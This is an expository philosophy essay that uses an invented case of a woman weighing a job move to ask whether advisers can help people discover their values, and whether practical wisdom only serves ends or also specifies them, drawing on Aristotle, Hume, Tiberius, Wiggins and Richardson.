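# Can advisers help people discover their own values, and what does wisdom contribute?

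## What it means to discover one's values with someone's help

People who face a hard decision often ask someone else to help them work out what they care about. They may turn to a friend or a counsellor, or to a doctor when two treatments carry different risks. Decision analysts help by breaking a choice into parts and scoring the options on each. More recently, people have begun to ask AI systems for the same help. When the help goes well, people tend to say that they have discovered their values, or at least become clearer about them.

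Saying that someone discovered their values with another person's help assumes that they had values definite enough to discover, and that the helper could draw these out without adding some of the helper's own. Both assumptions can be disputed. A much older disagreement is about what a good helper must be good at. The traditional answer is wisdom, but philosophers disagree about whether a wise person knows what is worth valuing or is only good at fulfilling values that come from elsewhere.

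### Ana's choice

In an invented case, a firm in another city offers Ana, who is 38, a job that pays better and interests her more than her present one. Her partner would rather stay where they live. Ana talks it over with an adviser, meaning any person or AI system that helps someone else think about a choice but leaves the decision to them. She tells the adviser she does not know what to do. She could mean several things by that, and the help she needs depends on which one she means.

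She may not know how long the hours are, whether the interesting part of the work will last beyond the first year, or whether her partner could come to like the other city. She may also have overlooked an option, such as asking the firm to let her work from home for half the week. She needs facts to settle these doubts, and she can get many of them by asking people who work there or by spending a week in the place.

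Or she may know the job well but not know which of her values it would serve. A value is something that a person judges worth caring about, cares about more steadily than a passing want, and uses to guide and assess her life. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, similarly describes values as the goals people plan around and use to judge how well they are doing. In her example, a person who values being a parent plans for time with her child, enjoys that time, feels disappointed if she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks how her life is going. People also generally expect to have reasons for their values.

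It helps to ask what Ana would want the job *for*. An end is what an action or plan is for, and a final end is one a person wants for its own sake. For Ana, the higher salary is probably a means to something else, perhaps security or an earlier retirement. Evenings with her partner are part of a shared life rather than a means to it. Tiberius makes the same distinction between running marathons as a means to health and playing the piano as a way of valuing music. If Ana says the job "would be good for me", her adviser cannot yet tell whether she means that it would pay for the life she wants or that the work itself would be part of that life.

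Ana's own reactions may not settle what she values. In the fullest case of valuing, a person's desires, feelings and judgements agree, but they can also conflict. Suppose Ana judges that her career matters a great deal, yet feels flat whenever she rereads the offer. According to a review of Tiberius's later book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius's theory allows two readings of such a conflict. Ana's flatness may be evidence that she values her career less than she thinks. Or she may really value it, but have feelings that will make it harder to live by that value. She would feel flat in either case, so an adviser would need to know more about her to tell which reading is right.

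Ana may be clear about all of this and still not know how much each thing counts. She then lacks settled value priorities (the relative importance a person gives her values at a particular moment), so she may have no preference between going and staying. A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a given choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the ranking belongs to someone, so "Ana prefers the new job" is a different claim from "the new job is better". In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) defends a more demanding definition for economics, on which a preference is a person's judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. On that definition, Ana has no preference as long as she favours one city for the work and the other for her partner and has not combined these into an overall judgement.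 *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects the definition and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of that kind. Ana's adviser can use the looser sense, provided that nobody confuses preferences with values. Two people might prefer the same job for opposite reasons, and Ana's preference might flip if the firm doubled the salary, without any change in what she values.

Ana faces a different difficulty if she puts her relationship first but cannot say what that commits her to. She wants a good life with her partner, but does not know whether that requires living in the same city all week, or rules out either of them giving up something large for the other. Tiberius notes that core values are often very general, and that a person has to make them more specific before she can pursue them. In an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, she gives the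 example of music. One person thinks fulfilling this value means playing an instrument at a high level, while another thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. A player who can no longer perform at that level might do well to change her standard, and can do so without giving up music. Tiberius makes a similar point about Jane, an imagined woman who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. A friend could help Jane look for another art in which to realise the same values.

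Ana may also doubt the values themselves. Perhaps the job attracts her mostly because it would impress people she knew at university, and she is not sure she ought to care so much about that. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes instrumental errors, which are false beliefs that a certain kind of life will satisfy one's priorities, from substantive errors, which are faults in the priorities themselves. Its example of a substantive error is someone who spends most of her time counting blades of grass and values nothing more. It is hard to believe that her life is going well for her, although she is getting exactly what she values. Theories that measure a person's good from her own point of view typically allow only for instrumental errors, so on those theories Ana's doubt about prestige would have to be about whether it gets in the way of other things she cares about.

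Ana may well have several of these doubts at once, and an adviser who mistakes one for another will give the wrong help. If she does not know what a good life with her partner requires, asking her to score it out of ten against salary will produce a number for something she has not yet identified. If she lacks only information about the hours, a long conversation about what she wants from life will waste her time. Advisers may also lack knowledge they need. According to Tiberius, a helper needs to know what a good life for the person is in broad terms, how it could be made specific, what would have to change, and which changes the person can make, and may be wrong about these things. Tiberius says nobody knows all of this perfectly, including the person whose life it is.

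### Practical wisdom, in Ana or in her adviser

Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is excellence in working out how to live and act well. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle approaches it by asking which people we credit with it. They deliberate well about what is good for them and about the good life in general, not only about something narrower, such as health or strength. Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, call practical wisdom an understanding of what matters and how to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's long list of what a wise person needs to know. Ana could use help with every item on it, including life's most important goals and values, the means of reaching those goals without sacrificing too much, the dangers on the way, and her own real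 motives.

The same encyclopedia entry describes the wise person as someone to go to for advice in difficult circumstances. Here the adviser is the wise one, but Ana may have some wisdom too. Swartwood and Tiberius describe a "reflective wisdom", which a person needs to live a good life from her own point of view. Someone who has it knows herself well enough to know what matters to her and what stands in the way, and can shift her attention from one value to another as the situation changes. The more of it Ana has, the less she depends on others to tell her what she cares about.

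Could Ana do without wisdom of her own and rely on her adviser's? Aristotle considers the objection that people who want to live well could just obey someone wise, since people who want to be healthy do not study medicine. He replies partly that wisdom is worth having for itself. He also holds that a good person acts from choice and for the sake of the acts themselves, and obedience alone would not make Ana act that way.

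Elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from what he calls understanding. A person uses practical wisdom to arrive at a command about what to do, and understanding only to judge soundly what someone else says about such matters. An adviser who listens to Ana, tells her where her reasoning seems weak and leaves the decision to her exercises something close to understanding in this sense.

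### Two senses of "specify"

The claim that wisdom is a means to realising our values and does not specify them could mean two different things, because "specify" has two senses.

Specifying an end can mean making a vague end definite enough to act on, as when a father turns "be a good parent" into "be home for dinner on weekdays". Ana would be specifying in this sense if she decided that a good life with her partner means living in one city and eating together most nights. But "specify" can also mean stating what is worth valuing. An adviser would be specifying Ana's values in that sense if he told her that her relationship deserves more devotion than her career, or that prestige deserves none. Swartwood and Tiberius illustrate the difference with kindness. To become wise, they say, a person may not need to deliberate about whether kindness is important, but she does need to deliberate about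 what it requires in particular situations.

So a person who calls wisdom a means may mean only that it doesn't tell us what is worth valuing. A wise adviser then wouldn't tell Ana whether to care about her partner or her career, but could spend hours helping her work out what caring about them involves. The person may also mean that wisdom doesn't make our ends definite, which would leave a wise adviser much less to do. Ana would have to arrive with specific ends, such as a certain income and dinner with her partner five nights a week, and the adviser would compare contracts, rents and train times.

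The difference is easy to miss because in both cases the adviser starts from an end that Ana already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* gives the example of someone who wants to resolve a dispute justly. She still has to determine what justice consists in under these circumstances, which is an ethical inquiry and not a purely instrumental one. Similarly, Ana can learn from a timetable how to get home by seven, but not whether two people who see each other only at weekends are sharing a life.

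The two senses can be hard to tell apart. If Ana concludes that a good life with her partner is compatible with four nights a week in another city, one friend may say that she has worked out what she wanted all along, and another that she has given up part of it.

### What wisdom does about ends, and whether advisers find them

Two questions therefore determine what an adviser could do for Ana. The first is how wisdom relates to a person's ends. Wisdom may help people achieve ends that it does not supply (the means view), help them work out what their vague ends amount to (the specification view), or include knowing what is worth valuing (the knowledge view).

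The second question is whether an adviser finds Ana's values or helps to make them. Suppose she cannot rank the new job against staying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes three ways in which a ranking can be incomplete. There may be exactly one way to complete it, most naturally because she has not reflected enough or lacks some knowledge. In that case she already has a full ranking, which introspection or inference could reveal. There may be several ways to complete it, and which one she will choose is undetermined. Or there may be no way to complete it, because the options differ in respects she cannot weigh against each other. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

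An adviser can discover Ana's ranking only if she already has one. If her ranking is incomplete and could be completed in several ways, two equally careful advisers might lead her to opposite rankings without either misreading her. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering the question. If Ana cannot compare the options at all, an adviser who presses her for a ranking will get an answer that does not represent anything she thinks.

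Tiberius expects a good deal of this openness in whole lives as well as in single choices. On her account, a set of lives would fulfil a person's values about equally well, with no single best one, and the set changes as the person makes choices. Someone who could once have been about equally fulfilled as a teacher, a doctor or a baker has a different set after twenty years of practising law. At 38, Ana has closed off some of the lives that were open to her at 20, and either moving to the other city or turning the job down would close off more.

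The answers to the two questions affect each other. If wisdom only finds means, an adviser needs to know Ana's ends before starting. If she has no definite ends, the adviser must either wait while she forms them or help her form them, and helping goes beyond finding means. If wisdom includes knowing what is worth valuing, gaps in Ana's ranking matter less, because the adviser has more to go on than her report. The adviser may also tell her that an end she is perfectly clear about is a poor one. Ana might then leave with better values than she brought, but she would not have discovered them in herself. If the adviser's skill lies in making vague ends definite, much depends on how vague Ana's were. If she could accept several readings of "a good life with my partner" equally well, the one the adviser happens to suggest first may become the one she lives by.

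## The view that wisdom serves values it does not supply

Ana's adviser might tell her that he will help her live the life she wants but will not tell her what to want. On the means view, he could still be wise, because wisdom is the ability to live by one's ends, and the ends come from elsewhere. Defenders of the view disagree about the source. Some readers of Aristotle say it is upbringing, and others say it is human nature. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume says it is the passions. Tiberius starts from whatever a person already cares about and can still endorse after thinking it over.

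### Aristotle on ends and what leads to them

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to convince. In the sixth book, he writes that virtue of character makes the goal right, while practical wisdom, a virtue of intellect, makes the means to it right.

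Many modern scholars have thought that Aristotle could not have meant the first of these statements literally. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle’s Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, traces their reluctance to a fear that ends we never reason about would have to be irrational, the products of mere desire. David Wiggins and others avoid this conclusion by noting that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" literally refers to things "toward" the end. They argue that working out what the end amounts to is one of those things. Cammack replies that this erases the distinction Aristotle was drawing, because if deliberating about what leads to an end already includes deliberating about what counts as the end, his denial no longer rules anything out.

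Cammack takes the denial literally and argues that nothing irrational follows from it, because Aristotle's deliberation is only one kind of reasoning. We deliberate only about things we could do or leave undone, which excludes geometry, the weather and another country's constitution, though we can think about all of them. Choice has the same limits. In his *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that nobody chooses to be healthy, but that people choose to walk or sit down for the sake of their health. When he inquires into happiness, he uses verbs that mean "consider", "examine" and "define", and Cammack finds no place where he speaks of deliberating about it.

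Aristotle's notion of a person's end is also narrow. He usually assigns ends to actions and crafts. Health, for example, is the end of walking, and wealth is the end of managing an estate. According to Cammack, the only ends he assigns directly to human beings as such are *eudaimonia*, a flourishing life, and the goods that make it up, such as health, friendship, honour and virtue. Going for a run may be the end of putting on one's shoes, but it is a means for the runner. Ana can therefore deliberate about taking the job, even after months of trying to get it, but not about whether friendship belongs in a good life, because that does not depend on what she decides.

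On this reading, human nature gives us our ends, and we recognise them through *nous*, the part of the intellect that grasps starting points without deriving them from anything else. Cammack thinks that rational action depends on our having some end that we did not choose. A person who had chosen all her ends could explain them only by saying that she had wanted them, so her reasoning would rest on a whim.

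An adviser who accepted all this would have less to discover about Ana than one might expect, because the ends on Cammack's list are so general that Ana and her partner share all of them. Ana has not ranked these ends, and the adviser could help her do that, since Cammack says that Aristotle has no objection to ranking goods or to putting one before another in a particular situation. But if Ana became convinced that companionship is part of a good life, she would have learned something about people in general, not about herself.

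### Character as the source of the goal

Moss (2011), in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right*, also reads Aristotle literally but finds the source of our ends in upbringing. On her reading, virtue of character is an excellent condition of the part of the soul that feels, desires and perceives, and people acquire it through practice. Someone who repeatedly acts well gradually forms a general impression of such action as good. The intellect then puts this impression into concepts, so that the person can deliberate from it, but adds nothing to its content. Moss can also cite the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle says that no reasoning leads us to the goal and that we must lay it down as a starting point. Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, sets out Moss's argument to oppose it.

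Suppose Ana grew up in a house where people dropped everything to help one another, and she enjoyed taking part. By the time she could ask whether loyalty mattered, it already looked good to her. An article on Moss's interpretation, *phronesis and contemplation*, concludes that a person can become practically wise without first working out a theory of happiness. On this view, her knowledge of what is good rests on perception. If so, an adviser who meets Ana at 38 would be too late to give her ends by argument, but he could help her put into words the ones she has.

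Moss and Cammack agree that deliberation does not produce our ends, but they explain bad people differently. For Moss, character sets the goal, so a bad character will set a bad one. Cammack argues that bad people start with the same ends as everyone else. They begin by taking pleasant shortcuts to things that everyone regards as good, and later stop recognizing which goods have limits. In her view, a man who pursues wealth without limit has misunderstood what a good life is, but he has not adopted a new ultimate end. If Ana had let her salary crowd out everything else, Cammack's adviser would think she had misjudged the place of money in a life she still wanted, while Moss's adviser might fear that she no longer wanted that life.

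### Hume on reason and the passions

Scholars often call the literal reading of Aristotle "Humean", after Hume's claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions Hume means desires and emotions of every kind, including calm ones such as kindness to children. In his view, reason discovers facts, including what causes what, and the passions make some of those facts matter to us. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that will not achieve what she wants. Even then, he says, the fault lies in the belief, not the passion.

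Ana may want to move partly because she thinks her partner would love living by the sea. If her partner actually hates the sea, reasoning can correct her belief and so remove that part of her wish. But if she simply wants more interesting work and has all the facts, there is nothing left for reasoning to correct.

Hume's view only partly resembles Aristotle's. Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal *right*, so even on Moss's reading a person can have the wrong goal, and a good upbringing is valuable because it prevents this. Hume thinks that we admire or condemn what people want out of sentiment, and that we cannot find a goal wrong by reason. An Aristotelian adviser who leaves Ana's ends alone therefore does so because deliberation is the wrong way to correct them, whereas a Humean adviser does so because there is nothing left to correct by reasoning once the facts are known.

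### Tiberius's four capacities

Tiberius's *The Reflective Life* (2008) argues that living well means living by values one can endorse on reflection, and that wisdom is a set of capacities for doing so. A person begins with the things she already cares about and asks whether she can stand by them, so she does not first need a list of what is worth caring about. This account of wisdom relies on neither a fixed human end nor a good upbringing.

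One of the capacities is perspective, which keeps a person's feelings and actions in proportion to what she thinks matters. Ana has lost perspective if she spends a week angry about who would pay for the removal van, even though she believes the money is trivial and her partner matters. An adviser might ask her what she would want to remember about that week, which would draw her attention back to a value she already has.

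But she can't do this all day. A wise person on Tiberius's account also has flexible attention. She can reflect when reflection helps and stop when it would get in the way of the things she values. If Ana spends dinner with her partner calculating whether such dinners are worth a smaller salary, she will hardly experience the dinner and so will learn little about what it is worth to her. When she visits the firm, she might do better to let the work absorb her for an afternoon and weigh the drawbacks on the train home.

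Self-awareness matters because people can sincerely hold values that they struggle to live by. Ana may have promised in every job to keep her weekends free and never managed it. A plan that depends on free weekends would then serve her relationship poorly, however much she values the relationship. Tiberius asks only for enough self-knowledge to choose and pursue one's values sensibly.

The optimism Tiberius includes is a realistic optimism about people, in contrast to cynicism about human nature, and not an expectation that the new job will go well. A cynic finds it hard to stay committed to friends, or to any project that depends on others behaving decently. If Ana assumes that her partner's attachment to the city is selfish, she will stop looking for an arrangement they could both accept.

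Ana can't learn from any of the four whether work matters more than companionship, but they may still lead her to give up one of her values. If she returns to her doubt about impressing people from university and, with some perspective, finds that she doesn't much mind what they think, she may stop caring about prestige. Wisdom would then have removed one of her ends, which seems to go beyond serving them.

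Defenders of the means view can reply that Ana dropped prestige for reasons of her own, because it didn't fit with other things she cared about and would not give up. This goes further than Hume, who would have let reason correct only her beliefs, but it brings in no outside value. If Ana had gone through the same exercise and still wanted to impress her old acquaintances, the four capacities alone would not have shown her that she was mistaken.

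### The clever villain

If wisdom is only skill in achieving one's ends, a skilful swindler seems to have it. A man who befriends lonely people for their savings may be patient, keep small irritations in proportion, and know his own weaknesses well enough to plan around them. He may even have thought about his life and been content with it.

Aristotle calls this man's ability cleverness, or cunning, which is the power to find and carry out whatever leads to a given aim. He praises it if the aim is fine and calls it mere knavery if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom requires this power but is not the same thing. Earlier in the sixth book, Aristotle grants that a clever bad man who achieves his aim has in one sense deliberated correctly. But the man has got himself "a great evil", and Aristotle reserves excellence in deliberation for people whose reasoning tends to attain something good.

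So Aristotle would not accept that wisdom is skill at achieving just any end. A defender of the means view can agree and add that a person is wise only if she is good at achieving *good* ends. This condition is consistent with the means view, because wisdom might require good ends but have no part in producing them. Similarly, a rescue requires someone to be in danger, but rescuers do not usually cause the danger.

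Much of what Aristotle says about vice fits this picture of dependence. He writes that someone ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees what he ought to act for, and that temperance is valuable partly because it preserves practical wisdom. When discussing cleverness, he says that only a good person sees the end, since vice distorts our view of it, and he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Moss can accept all of this by holding that good character keeps the right end in view and wisdom reasons from there.

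A chapter later, Aristotle adds that nobody can be good in the full sense without practical wisdom, which is a difficulty for her view. Piñeros Glasscock (2019), in *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, uses this to argue that character and wisdom together set a good person's ends. Some people naturally lean towards generosity or courage from childhood, but Aristotle compares this leaning to bodily strength, which is little use to someone who cannot see where he is going. It becomes full virtue only when wisdom guides it. If full virtue makes the goal right and includes wisdom, then wisdom helps make the goal right.

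Piñeros Glasscock also finds a problem with the contrast that the literal reading relies on. A few lines after assigning the goal to virtue, Aristotle says in a similar sentence that virtue makes our *choice* right, and that carrying it out belongs to another power. A reader who credits the goal to virtue alone would have to credit right choice to virtue alone too. But choice results from deliberation, and Aristotle says shortly afterwards that no choice is right without practical wisdom. He is therefore probably naming the main contribution of virtue and of practical wisdom, rather than completely separating their work.

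Sapkota reaches a similar conclusion from the context of the remark. Aristotle is answering someone who doubts that a good person has any use for practical wisdom. He supposes that a person is already good and argues that she would still need wisdom. Since he later denies that anyone can be fully good without it, the remark does not show that such a person's goals came from character alone. Sapkota's argument removes one piece of evidence for Moss's reading, but it doesn't establish what wisdom contributes to the goal.

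Gao (2021), in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, tries to say what that contribution is. Gao reconstructs Moss's argument as having two premises: virtue of character consists only in correct habituation, and correct habituation by itself determines the ends that a virtuous person pursues. Gao argues against both by pointing to the audience Aristotle wants for his lectures, people with good habits who already know that some actions are noble and others base. Aristotle says that his inquiry aims to make people good, but if good habits were enough, these listeners would not need the lectures. Gao argues that they lack an understanding of what makes an action noble or generous, and that they have to reach it by reasoning.

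Moss relies on a passage in which Aristotle says that habit makes us perfect in virtue, with no mention of teaching. Gao thinks Aristotle is describing how people start to become virtuous in their youth, and so is stressing the part they can work on early. That is plausible, but a defender of the means view could accept it by giving up the claim that habit alone makes us virtuous. Someone who already has generosity as an end can learn why it is good without acquiring a new end. Such a defender would find it harder to accommodate Gao's further claim that a person who reflects may *revise* her idea of what generosity is. If Ana grew up thinking that loyalty meant never moving away from the people one loves, and concludes after reflection that it does not, her upbringing no longer fully explains the end she acts on.

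The villain's case shows only that wisdom depends on good ends. The argument that wisdom also helps produce them has to come from what Aristotle says about full virtue and the use of teaching.

Tiberius has less need to exclude the villain. A swindler might conceivably achieve reflective wisdom. Most would find it difficult, since a man who uses affection to get at people's savings will have trouble standing by his own friendships when he reflects on them. But this is true only of most people, and an unusual swindler could be an exception. Anyone who thinks that such a swindler still lacks wisdom must mean more by "wisdom" than the four capacities.

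### Whether this makes wisdom too slight

Aristotle counts practical wisdom among the greatest goods, and an ability that only serves other things may not seem to deserve that rank. In *The Necessity of Practical Wisdom*, Fuentes (2025) raises a similar objection to a different reading, which he attributes to John Cooper. On that reading, practical wisdom supplies money, a home and free time so that a person can pursue theoretical wisdom, the contemplation of the highest truths. Fuentes argues that this contradicts Aristotle's praise of practical wisdom. The reading would also make practical wisdom a craft, judged by its products, although Aristotle says that good action is its own end.

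Moss does not reduce wisdom to earning a living, so the objection does not apply to her directly, but a version of it might. If character has already fixed what Ana should aim at, her wisdom could seem like the work of a good secretary, useful but easy to replace.

Fuentes shows how something can serve a further end and still be important. He distinguishes means that make an activity easier from means without which it could not take place. Eating before visiting an exhibition helps a person enjoy the pictures, but she needs sight to look at them at all. Some necessary means are also worth having for themselves, as when people study mathematics for its own sake and also live better because of it. Fuentes applies this to the way practical wisdom prepares a person for theoretical wisdom, but the reply works for ordinary lives too. Ana's ability to talk honestly with her partner about the job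 helps sustain their life together and is also part of what makes it a life together.

A different reply starts from what it takes to act well. In an example from Piñeros Glasscock, a woman decides to offer money to her brother, who is struggling but proud. She still has to find the right moment and the right words, and she ends up taking him out to lunch first. A surgeon also needs this kind of skill, so it can't be what makes wisdom special. For Piñeros Glasscock, the difference is that a treatment works equally well whether or not the person giving it understands it, but nobody acts virtuously without understanding what is good about the act. Similarly, someone who imitates Spanish sounds perfectly without knowing what they mean is not speaking Spanish. If an adviser wrote a kind and honest speech for Ana to read to her partner, she might deliver it without yet being kind or honest herself.

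This makes wisdom part of good action rather than a means to it. But a defender of the means view who borrows the reply must then accept that a wise person understands why her end is good. Neither cleverness nor a well-trained liking would give her that understanding.

Moss can answer the objection without that commitment, because she counts so much as leading to the goal. As Sapkota reports her reading, people use practical wisdom both to find efficient means and to work out what would be just, generous or courageous in particular circumstances, while character supplies a goal as general as acting virtuously. Sapkota admits that he and Moss disagree partly because he uses "end" for something concrete and she uses it for something general. If character gives Ana only the aim of treating her partner well, she needs wisdom to work out whether she can do that while spending four nights a week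 in another city. Few people would call that a small task, but it is no longer obvious that she would be looking for a means.

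## The view that wisdom works out what our ends amount to

If Ana is cold and wants something to cover herself with, she can start looking at once, because she knows roughly what counts as a covering. But if she wants a good life, she can't tell whether the new job would bring her closer to one until she has some idea of what a good life would be for her. On the specification view, working out what a good life would be is a large part of practical wisdom.

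In his book on the movement of animals, Aristotle imagines someone who reasons that he needs a covering and a cloak is a covering, so he must make a cloak. Jagannathan (2017), in *The Labors of Wisdom*, points out that this man starts from a definite problem. But someone who sets out to act well, or even to live for pleasure, has to take stock of her circumstances before she knows what she is looking for. Jagannathan compares such ends to health. What health amounts to depends on the patient's body, so a doctor has to examine the patient before deciding what it is.

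### Instruments and constituents

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two ways an action can be "toward" an end. It may be an instrument that causes the end, as a drug relieves pain, or a constituent, whose existence already counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. Ana's evenings with her partner are constituents of their shared life, while the train home is only an instrument.

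The difference matters when Ana considers substitutes. Jagannathan imagines a traveller who wants to be in Prague. If trying to buy a ticket to Warsaw reliably got him one to Prague, he would try to buy the Warsaw ticket, because all that matters about an instrument is what it causes. Ana can choose between trains in the same way. But she can swap weekday evenings for long weekends only if the weekends would also be a way of sharing a life, and to judge that, she has to think about what sharing a life is.

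Wiggins holds that Aristotle assigns this kind of thinking to practical wisdom. Part of his evidence is Aristotle's remark that choice reveals character better than actions do. This would be odd if choice concerned only instrumental means, since a generous person and a miser may choose the same train. It makes more sense if choices express people's different ideas of a good life, so that a self-indulgent man's choices show what he has wrongly taken the end to be.

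Wiggins also relies on a sentence in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1142b31–33), where Aristotle describes excellence in deliberation as being correct about what conduces to the end, "whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". Wiggins takes "whereof" to refer to the end, so that a wise person judges truly what the end is. The sentence fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because the Greek is as ambiguous as the English. "Whereof" could also refer to what conduces to the end, which would give wisdom no role in judging the end itself. Readers who take literally Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends would prefer that interpretation.

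The philosopher Aurel Kolnai thought Aristotle's denial was false and argued the opposite in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends". People have many ends, and pursuing one usually means giving up some of another. Ana can't decide whether the job is a good means to financial security without asking whether the security is worth the evenings she would lose, which is a question about her ends. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, similarly starts from the fact that ends conflict and people have to ask which should give way.

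Cammack could accept this much, since she doesn't object to ranking ends that people already have. Even if people deliberate about their ends, they may not do it rationally. Ana might deliberate for a month and then choose by whatever she felt that morning. Richardson acknowledges this problem in his next chapter, *Specifying ends*, where he worries that showing that deliberation can concern ends may be only a verbal victory. He begins his defence by defining what it is for one end to specify another, which is meant to distinguish specifying from finding means and from applying a rule by deduction.

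### When one end specifies another

Suppose Ana tells her adviser that she wants to be there for her family, meaning her partner and her parents. If a rail strike makes her miss her mother's birthday, she hasn't given up that end, because she didn't mean she would be there on every possible occasion. Richardson thinks most of the ends and norms people start from hold only generally, as Ana's does. To compare two of them, he imagines each without its exceptions and calls the result its "absolute counterpart". The absolute counterpart of Ana's end is always being there for her family.

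Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's conditions as he states them for norms. One norm specifies another if:

1. everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of the new norm also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the old one;
2. the new norm adds substance, such as what is to be done, where, when, how, by whom or to whom, or how an end is to be pursued or conceived, and does not merely rearrange the logic or create an exception;
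3. what it adds is relevant to the old norm.

Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, lists a further condition, that both norms be of the same type. For instance, a permission cannot specify a requirement.

Ana's adviser might suggest "Be there for my family by living with my partner during the week, giving our evenings my attention, and going to my parents when they need me." This specifies Ana's end because it adds details of where, when, how and to whom that all bear on being there for someone, and because anyone who always did what it describes would always be there for her family. It also rules out some things that the original end left open, such as living apart during the week and telephoning every night.

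Now suppose the adviser suggests "make sure my family never has to worry about money". Ana could fully achieve this from another continent without seeing them for years, so the suggestion fails the first condition and replaces her end with a different one. The new end may be a good one, and it may even be more urgent if her parents will soon need expensive care. But if Ana adopts it, she has changed her mind about what to pursue, and an adviser who tells her that this is what she meant by "being there" is misleading her.

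Other candidates fail for different reasons. "Be there for my family unless a really good job comes up" only adds an exception. "Be there for my family and learn Italian" meets the first condition, since anyone who does both is there for their family, but learning Italian has nothing to do with being there for them, unless her partner's relatives are Italian.

Some specifications that seem obvious fail the first condition. Ana could make her end more definite with "Be home for dinner on weekdays", follow it every night, and still spend dinner answering messages from work. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) reports that Richardson makes the same complaint about an example from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the field's best-known textbook, meant to specify the principle of respect for autonomy with the rule that doctors should follow a patient's advance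 directive whenever it is clear and relevant. But a patient may change her mind and lose the capacity to decide before she has updated the document. A doctor who then follows the directive obeys the rule without respecting her autonomy.

Rules like these are best treated as shorthand. If Ana's rule is really "be there for my family *by* being home for dinner", the original end is still part of it, and a distracted dinner doesn't satisfy it. People use the short version because it is easier to remember and check, but Ana may keep following it for years after it has stopped helping her be there for her family.

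Ana might spend four nights a week in the other city and talk to her partner every evening. Richardson's conditions cannot settle this case until she has decided whether being there for someone requires being in the same place. To apply the first condition, she must already be able to recognise cases of being there, and she is unsure about this one. The conditions are better at exposing a clear replacement than at settling doubtful cases, which are the ones she most needs help with.

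More detail might not remove the doubt. Furlan argues that no finite set of rules can capture a moral concept in non-moral terms, a claim he traces to Aristotle and the philosopher John McDowell. For example, no list of non-moral features would let someone who didn't already understand kindness pick out kind acts. If being there for one's family is like kindness in this respect, any rule Ana writes in terms of hours and addresses will eventually give the wrong answer, and she will need some other way to notice when it does.

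Furlan also thinks that Richardson wants two incompatible things. A specification is supposed to stay true to the original norm, because whatever satisfies the new norm satisfies the old one, but it is also supposed to change what people are committed to. In simple cases these aims don't conflict. When Ana decides that "being there" means living with her partner during the week, she keeps her old end and accepts a new limit. Furlan's worry has more force when she revises a specification, as Nordgren says people may always do. If she goes from "living together during the week" to "weekends and emergencies", both can be faithful to "being there", but neither is a narrower version of the other. A person could move by such steps from a demanding end to an easy one without noticing that she had given anything up.

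### What makes one specification better than another

Ana could specify her end in several ways that meet all the conditions. She needs some reason to prefer one of them, because otherwise her choice is arbitrary.

Richardson looks for the reason in Ana's other ends. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he notes that a person's other ends, some of them conflicting, bear on how best to specify any one end, and he asks how to avoid specifying it arbitrarily. His answer is coherence, meaning that a specification is better if it makes a person's ends fit together and support one another. Ana wants interesting work as well as time with her family. If being there for them means being at home every evening, the two will constantly conflict. If it means being dependable, so that her partner and parents know when they will see her and can count on her in a crisis, there is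 more room for both.

*On value compatibility* applies this method to distributing vaccines in a pandemic. Treating people with equal moral concern could mean spending the same on each person, giving equal access to those in equal need, or making everyone equally healthy, among other things. Only some of these readings are compatible with the other values a health service has to respect, so officials have a reason to choose among them before weighing equality against anything else.

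But Ana could make her ends cohere in more than one way. She could read "being there" loosely enough to allow the job, or "interesting work" loosely enough that a demanding project in her current post would count. Either reading would make her ends consistent, but her choice between them would determine which city she lived in. Coherence rules out combinations of ends that she could never live by, but it leaves open which end she should reinterpret.

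Wiggins emphasises how well a person appreciates her situation. On his reading of Aristotle, a wise person is good at noticing which of her concerns are relevant in a situation, and she couldn't do this just by following a general rule. Suppose Ana visits her parents and sees that her father has left two months of post unopened. Nobody has asked her for anything, and there is no crisis. She may realise that being there for them now means being close enough to notice such things, which she couldn't do by calling weekly or promising to come in an emergency. She has made her end more definite by looking at the situation in front of her rather than by comparing one end with another.

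This explains how someone might arrive at a good specification, but it gives her little help in detecting a bad one. Ana's partner might look at the same pile of envelopes and conclude that her father needs an accountant. If they disagree, each can only ask the other to look again. Wiggins would probably accept this, since he doubts that there is any formula for such cases. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, replies that appreciation of the situation is compatible with a single highest end. A person would still need to read her circumstances well, because they would affect how she could achieve that end, but she could now compare her various goods. This reply requires a claim about what the highest end is, which Ana can't learn by looking at the envelopes.

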